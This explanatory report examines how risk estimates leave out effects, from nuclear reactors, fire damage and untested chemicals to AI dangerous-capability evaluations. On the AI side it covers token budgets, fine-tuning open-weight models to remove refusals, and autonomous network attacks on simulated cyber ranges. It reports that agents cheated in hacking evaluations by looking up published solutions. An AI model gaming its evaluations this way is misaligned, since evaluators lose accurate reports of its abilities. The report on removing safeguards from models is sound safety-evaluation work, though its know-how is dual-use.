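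Analysing reactors separately can therefore hide the chance of several releases at once. It can also understate the risk for each reactor, because it assumes that the plant next door is intact and its crew is free to help.

The comparison between the 1975 prediction and experience also depends on how one counts Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents, or one in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is within the predicted range. But three cores melted at Fukushima, so counting cores gives five, or one in about 3,000 reactor-years, which is just outside the range. Five is the fairer count for comparing rates because the prediction is per reactor. The five melts aren't five independent pieces of evidence, though, because the three at Fukushima had a common cause.

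### Fire damage in nuclear war plans

Analysts may also leave out a known hazard because they judge its effect too uncertain to predict. If they leave its line blank and add up the rest, they are counting it as zero. If they know the effect lies between 5 and 40 units, they also know that zero is wrong. Uncertainty about the size of an effect doesn't make it equally likely to be positive or negative.

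American nuclear war planners left fire out of *damage expectancy*, the damage they expected a particular weapon to do to a particular target. According to Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, planners never included fire because it was difficult to quantify. Predicting blast damage required less detailed information about the target, so blast got more attention and money, and scientists came to understand it fairly well. Fire remained hard to predict partly because so few people had studied it.

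Planners must have known about the danger of fire. Nobody had predicted the firestorms that followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Frankel and colleagues report that postwar investigators attributed most of the estimated 200,000 casualties to burns. Few scientists realized how far the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could reach until a test high above the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away. Planners then left the pulse out of damage expectancy too, because it was difficult to quantify.

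In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford researcher Lynn Eden attributes the neglect of fire to the way organisations define their problems. The US Air Force believed in precision bombing, so it learned to predict how blast would damage a chosen target, and experts outside the military strengthened this bias. *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, published by her own research centre, CISAC, quotes her estimate that a firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage". It adds that the government therefore built far more warheads than its war plans needed.

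The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) sharply disagrees with Eden in a review with the same title as the book, *Whole World on Fire*. He argues that no reliable calculations of mass fires existed until the 1980s. He reads Eden as alleging a conspiracy, but sees only inertia and overworked officials. He also writes that blast destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than the mass fires did, and that Eden's main example, a bomb exploding at ground level, exaggerates the relative importance of fire because a skilled planner would normally explode the bomb higher up to increase the blast.

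Harold Brode, who spent decades calculating blast and whose later work on fire Eden uses, replied in her defence in *Book Review on Fire* (Brode, 2005). He points out that blast itself starts fires. He says the official surveyors at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to measure blast damage and were annoyed when fire got in the way. He believes early targeting might have been different if planners had put the same effort into understanding fire. He too doubts that there was a conspiracy.

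Figures for Hiroshima support Brode on the importance of fire but don't refute Zimmerman on area. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, cites a National Academies study as reporting that 92 per cent of the city's buildings were damaged or destroyed. Of these, fire completely destroyed 63 per cent, and blast alone completely destroyed 5 per cent. Some buildings may have burned after blast had already wrecked them, so these shares don't show how far each effect would have reached without the other.

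On predictability, Zimmerman gives a good reason why planners had no number for fire before the 1980s, but that doesn't justify using zero. The lack of calculations also can't explain why planners nearly added fire predictions in the early 1990s, as Eden recounts, and then didn't.

The best defence of leaving fire out is that it can be a cautious way to plan an attack, since a commander who must be sure of destroying a factory shouldn't rely on a fire that rain might prevent. In an invented example, a plan requires the destruction of 120 factories. Each warhead destroys 4 by blast, and fire would usually destroy another 8. A planner who counts only blast orders 30 warheads, although 10 would usually be enough. Fire from all 30 would burn much more than the factories, including homes, so an estimate of civilian deaths that used the same blast-only figures would be far too low.

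### Chemicals that nobody has tested

Chemical regulation has a similar gap. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a committee of the National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses health risks. When the agency lacked enough data to judge whether a chemical causes cancer, it assigned no potency (a measure of cancer risk per unit of dose), so the calculation implicitly treated the chemical as posing no cancer risk. The committee called this the "untested-chemical assumption" and noted that the vast majority of chemicals in production lacked at least one of the standard toxicity values.

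For harms other than cancer, the agency's rule could protect people less when the evidence was more uncertain. Toxicologists typically find a dose that doesn't visibly harm animals, then divide it by uncertainty factors, often 10 for each gap in the evidence, to get a *reference dose* that should be safe for people. If the animal dose is 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, uncertainty factors that multiply to 1,000 give a reference dose of 0.03 milligrams, and factors that multiply to 3,000 give 0.01. But the agency didn't let the product exceed 3,000. If the factors multiplied to 10,000, it set no reference dose, and its air, drinking-water and hazardous-waste programmes treated the chemical as though it needed no regulation.

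Treating untested hazards as zero distorts decisions about replacing one chemical with another. If a factory's cleaning solvent has a measured risk of 3 cancers per million workers, and the manufacturer offers an untested substitute with a calculated risk of zero, the switch appears to prevent 3 cancers per million workers, whatever the substitute really does. A company that pays for tests may end up with a higher calculated risk than a competitor that doesn't test. On a contaminated site with dozens of chemicals, the risk estimate depends entirely on the few that toxicologists have studied.

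The committee proposed to give an untested chemical the range of potencies seen in tested ones, including a realistic chance that it is harmless. Analysts could then narrow the range using information about the chemical's structure and short-term tests. Suppose 60 per cent of comparable chemicals are harmless, 30 per cent have a potency of 1 and 10 per cent have a potency of 20. The most likely potency is zero, but the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.3. An analyst who adds up the risks from many such chemicals should use 2.3 for each, because the few dangerous ones account for most of the total.

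This method could exaggerate the danger. Scientists often choose chemicals for long-term tests because they already suspect them, so the tested ones may be more harmful than the rest. The National Academy of Sciences report acknowledges this and therefore recommends estimating the chance of zero potency from data. It also says that full use of the method would take 10 to 20 years of work, and that there was too little data even to begin on harms such as damage to a child's developing brain. An imperfect average still seems better than zero for comparing solvents, provided the analyst states where it came from.

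### Castle Bravo and the wrong culprit

Once an omission is discovered, people may be too quick to blame it for whatever went wrong. Ord and colleagues, like many others, attribute Castle Bravo's unexpected 15-megaton yield to the neglect of lithium-7. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as 5 to 6 megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives it as 6 to 7. By either figure, the yield was more than twice what was expected.

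The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute little, but very fast neutrons can make tritium from it too.

The timing seems to support the usual explanation. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) traces what physicists knew about the reaction. Its likelihood is measured in millibarns, a unit for the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. A paper published on 1 March 1954, the day of the test, estimated 50 millibarns for one way in which fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7. By July, Los Alamos had put the total at 325, close to the modern value of 302. So the designers had treated the reaction crudely, and the large error would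 have made the predicted yield too low.

Yet Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos call the explanation false. Calculations with the laboratory's modern computer codes show that lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to the yield. They were surprised enough to ask Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for an independent check, and a colleague there got similar results with Livermore's own codes. Their article doesn't give lithium-7's share of the yield and refers to a separate Los Alamos report for the calculations, so readers can't check the size of the effect from the article alone. Still, the calculations are better evidence than the older accounts, which inferred the cause from the designers' poor handling of lithium-7.

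The real cause is unknown and may never be fully known, since few documents from the time explain how scientists resolved the discrepancy. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers may have used poor *equations of state*, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature. Castle Bravo is therefore a doubtful example of a missed source of energy, though the prediction was clearly badly wrong.

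To blame an omission for an error, an investigator has to show that the omitted effect was real, acted in the right direction and was large enough to explain the error. If the modern calculations are right, the designers could have used the correct value for lithium-7 in 1954 and still predicted far too small an explosion.

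## AI tests that leave out what improves performance

Evaluators of an AI model can often add an omitted effect and rerun the test, which nobody can do with Castle Bravo. They can give the model more computing power, better tools or extra training, and measure how much its score rises. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a system's best performance *elicitation*. Tests of dangerous abilities often don't bring out a model's best performance, usually to save money.

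### Why a score is a lower bound

A test score shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the model's capability. A model that fails to break into a test computer may lack the ability, or it may have run out of computing power or lacked a useful tool.

Write *s*(*h*) for the model's success rate when someone uses it in way *h*. Let *E* be the ways that the evaluators tried and *A* the ways open to an attacker. If *A* includes everything in *E*, then

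max *s*(*h*) over *A* ≥ max *s*(*h*) over *E*

because having more options can't make the best one worse. Some additions do lower scores. Long runs, for example, sometimes lead a model astray, but an attacker who notices can go back to short ones. Effects missing from a bridge model may raise or lower the sag, whereas untried ways of using an AI model can only raise its best result.

The worst behaviour that testers find is likewise a lower bound on the worst the system can produce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to all tests that only feed a model inputs and read its outputs.

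A model's test score is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with it only if the attacker can do everything the evaluators did. If the test software shows the model whether each answer is right, the score isn't a lower bound for an attacker who can't check the answers. The successes must also reflect ability rather than luck. A program that guesses at random among four answers is right a quarter of the time, but it scores about 94 per cent if the evaluators count the best of ten tries at each question (1 − 0.75¹⁰). *The Capability Frontier* corrects for both the underestimate from a single run and the overestimate from picking the best of several noisy runs.

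### What can be added after the test

The company that gave its model 50 hacking exercises fixed many conditions that its users can change (the right-hand column is invented):

| Left out | In the company's test | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $20 per attempt | $500 per attempt |
| Tools | A command line | Internet access and professional hacking software |
| Repeated attempts | One | A hundred |
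| Further training | None | Extra training on hacking exercises |
| Human help | None | An expert who points out the promising leads |
| Later improvements | This year's supporting software | Next year's |

The last row is easy to overlook because the model doesn't change. An AI agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that passes it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. With a technique called compaction, the scaffold replaces the older part of a long record with a summary so the model can keep working far beyond that limit. Anyone can add such a technique to a model, even if the developer tested the model without it.

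### The computing budget

Evaluators usually measure computing in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A run's budget normally counts text again each time the model rereads it, so a long task can use millions of tokens.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested whether the usual budget caps were too low. They ran older models and models released in November 2025 on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved a further 8 per cent or so of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the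 success rate.

Longer attacks show a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, in two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22.

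A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, finished the whole attack. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, no model did so with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completed attacks.

The effect of extra tokens varies on tasks other than hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks.

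| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

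The averages for mathematics and expert knowledge have a spread of more than 10 points either way, and the mathematics result rests on only twelve problems. The small gains in software are compatible with the July article, in which AISI reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks. AISI's figure is for a rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues started from budgets that were already large. Most of the gain comes between 1 million and 7 million tokens, so testers who stop at 1 million miss it.

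Readers often can't tell which kind of test they are looking at. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks and found that 42 of the sources did not state the token budget.

### Repeated attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer within a run. Compared with the first answer alone, this raised the share of tasks solved by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 if it didn't. They left out that exam's multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by guessing repeatedly. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, so the larger gain is the better guide to that kind of misuse. Someone who asks for medical or biological advice may not find out for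 weeks whether it worked.

The HealthBench results show why a flat curve is not an upper bound on performance. Extra tokens hardly raised the score, but when the researchers split the largest budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best, the share of answers above a set quality rose from 50 to 78 per cent. They checked that errors by the AI grader didn't explain the rise. Only a user who can recognise the best answer would get this gain. Without feedback, the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The study's curves can't show this decline, because a success still counts after the model has replaced it.

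### When the cap decides the verdict

To show what is at stake, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. Suppose a company has decided that 20 per cent would be too dangerous. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.64 doublings, so if success grows with the logarithm of the budget, each doubling adds 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points. With *B* for the budget in millions of tokens, the success rate in per cent is

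*s* = 5 + 5.4 log₂(*B* / 2)

| Cap in tokens | Success rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Below the limit |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Below the limit |
| 20 million | 23% | Above the limit |
| 50 million | 30% | Above the limit |

The model crosses the limit at about 14 million tokens. A company that tests it with 2 million finds it 15 points below the limit, but anyone who can pay for 50 million tokens can raise the score by 25 points. This can happen without cheating, since the company may just be reusing last year's cap of 2 million.

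A limit on a test score is clear only when stated with the computing budget it was set for. If a company chose its limit with a small budget in mind, raising the cap on computing is not enough. The company may have considered a score of 20 per cent dangerous because a model that does so well in a short run would do much better in a long one. In that case, the limit already allows for some of the missing computing, and the company should restate it for the larger budget.

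### The estimated pace of progress

The cap also affects how fast AI seems to improve. AISI tracks a model's *time horizon* for hacking, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. The horizon of the best models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

A fixed token cap shortens the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens, so the cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, and found that the tokens needed grew with the time a human needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. An hour-long task would then need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This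 mostly implies faster growth than the fitted powers, so it is only a rough guide.

A small token budget lowers newer models' results more than older ones', because newer models can do more of the long tasks. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. If the doubling times were 50 and 80 days, the horizon would grow 16-fold in 200 days with the larger budget and less than 6-fold with the smaller one.

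Because the effect of the cap grows, an evaluator can't measure it once and add the same correction to every later score. The best way to use a token budget also changes. Older models gained more from many separate attempts, but on FrontierMath three of the newer models solved fewer problems when McFadyen and colleagues split the tokens across ten attempts instead of using them all on one. The trend isn't uniform, though. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set.

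### Further training as a worst-case test

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download the model and train it further. A developer can't withdraw such an open-weight model after release, and tests of the released version don't cover the versions others may make from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls it necessary to test a model before release by training it further as an attacker would.

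OpenAI ran such a test on its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it hardly ever refused. Then they trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

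Training had a large effect on one biology test. The released model scored zero on long questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer, not because it lacked knowledge. After training, it exceeded the human expert score of about 20 per cent. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Extra training barely helped with hacking, raising the score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the range of chance. The model had a browser but didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of runs, and browsing produced useful information in only 4 per cent. Its failures came mostly from poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. In simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. The hints are a small substitute for a skilled human partner, and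 they suggest that a model that scores zero alone might score higher with an expert. The study didn't measure how much a real expert would add.

Wallace and colleagues compared the trained versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and scored lower on the others. It also scored lower on every hacking test. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of the open models then available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, another AI company, reports reaching a similar conclusion about its model Inkling after its own fine-tuning study.

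Whether OpenAI's comparison was cautious depends on the claim. The team didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. For the claim that gpt-oss was below a dangerous level, the remaining omissions make the comparison less cautious. The training set was fairly small, the scaffold was simple, and the team didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Any error in OpenAI's judgement of o3 would also affect the comparison with that model. Wallace and colleagues call their estimates noisy and warn that a series of releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

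### The attacker with unlimited money

A critic can object that this reasoning gives testers no point at which to stop. They could always add another million tokens or another month of training, so no test would ever be complete, and the result would describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Logarithmic growth strengthens the objection, because each further gain of the same size takes twice as many resources as the one before.

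Many tests are still cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 exercises in its hacking set would cost about $3,550. Training a model further costs much more, but people have already done part of what the attacker in OpenAI's study was assumed to do. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since the model's release. Removing refusals takes much less skill and money than the rest of OpenAI's procedure, so these versions don't show that anyone has repeated the specialised training.

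For larger budgets, evaluators can report success as a curve over cost instead of choosing one attacker, and readers can find the point that matches the attacker they worry about. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the cheap end shows what people with few resources could do and the expensive end what well-funded groups could do. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. The curve also stays useful when prices fall, since a criminal gang may later be able to afford a run that only a government can afford today.

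Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which this is lowest, to avoid overspending. In the threshold example, if a million tokens cost $1 and every attempt uses its whole budget, the cost per success is lowest at 3 million tokens, at about $37, and rises to $167 at 50 million. But at 3 million tokens the model succeeds only 8 per cent of the time, far below the company's limit of 20 per cent. A test that stops at this budget is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Attackers can't always make up for short runs by repeating them, because no run of 3 million tokens can complete a task that needs 30 million.

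A natural limit on a test's computing budget is the cost of hiring a person for the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising spending on computing. Models now do larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and models may also be using more computing relative to what a person would cost for the same task. A billion tokens at $1 per million cost $1,000, which is a lot for an hour's work but very little for several weeks of an engineer's time.

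Besides money, the risk of detection can limit an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking exercises at least once. Someone searching publicly available code for weaknesses on a private computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

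AISI acknowledges that its March study covered only hacking tasks and that its samples were too small to estimate exact success rates. The study also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, and it cites results from METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, suggesting that the growth may not continue for all software tasks. AISI expects extra computing to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. It is also working on ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones, but a curve that rises steadily up to 50 million tokens may flatten or steepen beyond that, so evaluators will still need some large runs.

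## AI tests that leave out real-world difficulties

An AI model can also look more capable in a test than it would be in use. Evaluators usually give it clear instructions and an environment that doesn't react, and they score the result with a program. In the real world, an attacker may face a security team that cuts the connection, and a programmer's work has to satisfy the colleagues who will maintain it.

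A model's test score is a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker using that model only if the attacker faces the same task as the model did in the test. Better tools raise both the test score and the success rate at the real task, but every difficulty missing from the test lowers only the real success rate. A test without defenders therefore gives a lower bound for attacks on undefended networks, but no bound for attacks on defended ones.

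### A network with nobody watching

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The attack runs from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps with the same limit of 100 million tokens.

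A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 successes with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent, so chance could explain the difference between the two versions on this network.

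The network was an easy target. The model started with access to it, and the designers had planted a route to the goal. There were no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own once it had been given access to the network. It said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

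Suppose the test had included the missing alarms, and each of the 32 steps independently had a chance *q* of alerting defenders, who would then end the attack. The chance of finishing unnoticed would be (1 − *q*)³², so the newer version's success rate would fall from 60 per cent to 60 × (1 − *q*)³² per cent.

| Chance of an alarm at each step | Chance of no alarm in 32 steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
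| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

The score of 6 in 10 is compatible with every row, and nobody has measured *q* for this network. A model with a reason to avoid alarms might trigger fewer of them.

The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. AISI also warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers. The newer version finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

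### Adding defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders into four simulated networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. In two of the networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker had an hour to capture hidden targets, and the researchers compared defending one machine with defending all of them. In the other two, a technology company's network and a military exercise, they counted the machines the attacker controlled and compared a small model, alias2-mini, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender.

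| Network | No defender | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 targets | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 targets | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Military exercise | 16 machines, some outside the original 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The paper's summary gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0 to 55 per cent. The upper figure comes from the technology company, which lost 6 machines with a defender and 11 without one. The range leaves out the weaker defences of the technology company and of the networks of 6 and 30 machines, where the attacker still took 60 to 85 per cent of what there was to take. Even in the run where the technology company lost only 6 machines, the attacker gained control of its central user account system.

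Some of the defenders' successes are also less impressive than they look. On the network of 30 machines, the stronger defence worked by making every server unreachable, which would have shut out the company's own staff and customers. The score didn't penalise this because it counted only captured targets. The defenders of the technology company and those in the military exercise also knew the whole network, had its administrative passwords and started half an hour early.

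Individual runs also varied a great deal. In an earlier session at the technology company, with no defender, the attacker took only 6 machines because several workstations crashed. It took the same number against the strongest defender, so the fall from 11 to 6 may partly reflect luck, although the attack also took three times as long. In the military exercise, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to win without a defender, while the defended runs ended after about 7 and 5 hours, when the attacker was making no progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the small model's success there mainly to the network's existing protection, such as strong passwords, which the attacker had eventually overcome in the undefended sessions.

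Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the technology company's network and the military exercise. Their results still show that the effect of defenders can range from none to total. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score from a test without defenders by multiplying it by a standard factor.

### A hardened network

In July 2026, AISI still described its simulated networks as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for alerts. By December it had tested models on a harder network, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no planted route to the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2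 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack. It also left out other things, which don't all affect the result in the same direction.

| Condition in the test | Compared with an attack on a real company |
|---|---|
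| Nobody responds to alarms | Makes the model look more capable |
| Some Windows protections were off for technical reasons | Makes the model look more capable |
| A set-up error put the model further inside the network than intended | Makes the model look more capable |
| No human expert helps the model, and its software and budget could be better | Makes the model look less capable |
| The network is small, with no real users, cloud services or old systems | Could do either |

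The last row is ambiguous because old, forgotten systems often give attackers a way in, while cloud services may have defences that the simulation lacked.

AISI called the findings a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable as a description of the models' technical ability to break into such a network, since better tools could only help, but not of their ability to succeed against a company with a security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

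But the difficulties left out of the test matter only for companies that have them. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Other evidence on defended systems is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but had no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. On evasion, the skill that matters most when somebody is watching, it scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51, so the two models that Zero Energy separated completely were almost equal. AISI staff also used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's own defended cloud platform. They found a real flaw that would have let an attacker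 impersonate other users, but the models were helping the owners search and didn't have to hide.

### What an automatic score misses

Programs mark most AI tests, because people are too slow and expensive to check thousands of answers. A program can check only what its developers thought to specify. In one exercise by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacking agent captured 19 of 27 targets, but the logs showed that it had looked up published solutions. The researchers could verify only 14 of the captures as its own work. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

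A solution that passes automatic tests without cheating can still be of little use. In August 2025, METR gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38 per cent of the time. When people reviewed the code, they found none of it ready to use, because tests were missing, the documentation was poor or the code was untidy. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

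METR repeated the comparison in 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems. A program checks each solution by running the project's own tests. Four people who maintain some of these projects reviewed AI solutions and would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed. They also rejected about a third of the human solutions that the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted for this inconsistency. The comparison still favours human programmers in one respect, because they normally revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and the AI models could not.

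OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench also found errors that make models look worse than they are. In 2024, software developers who checked the original problems for OpenAI judged that about 61 per cent had tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI kept the 500 problems that passed this check as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it audited 138 of these that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent still had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores, and it stopped recommending the benchmark.

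About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the set, have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the original programmer's, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and a model could score higher only by remembering or guessing the original solution.

Each audit could find only some kinds of error. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which is where overly strict tests show up. METR's reviewers looked at problems that models passed, which are more likely to have overly lenient tests because those tests let bad solutions through. An evaluator who audits only failures will therefore conclude that scores are too low, while auditing only successes leads to the opposite conclusion.

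### Trials with people

Many safety questions depend on how much a model helps the person using it. Evaluators can measure this directly in a randomised trial, where they provide the model to randomly chosen people, or for randomly chosen tasks, and compare results with and without it.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The tools' high benchmark scores had given no indication of this slowdown.

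The February 2026 follow-up, which used newer tools, suggested that AI saved time rather than adding it. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new participants, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. By then, many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. These were probably the tasks on which AI saved the most time, so METR believed that its estimate, which left them out, was lower than the true benefit.

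AI models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and one concern is that they could help beginners with work that might lead to a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with AI models, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

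In the trial, 5.2 per cent of the group with AI (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it (about five people). The trial found no evidence that AI helped beginners complete the sequence, but so few people succeeded that it probably would not have detected even a doubling of the rate.

The separate tasks are more informative. The AI group did better at four of the five. At growing cells, for instance, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, although chance could explain that difference. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The results rule out a tenfold increase for beginners using those models, but not a moderate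 one.

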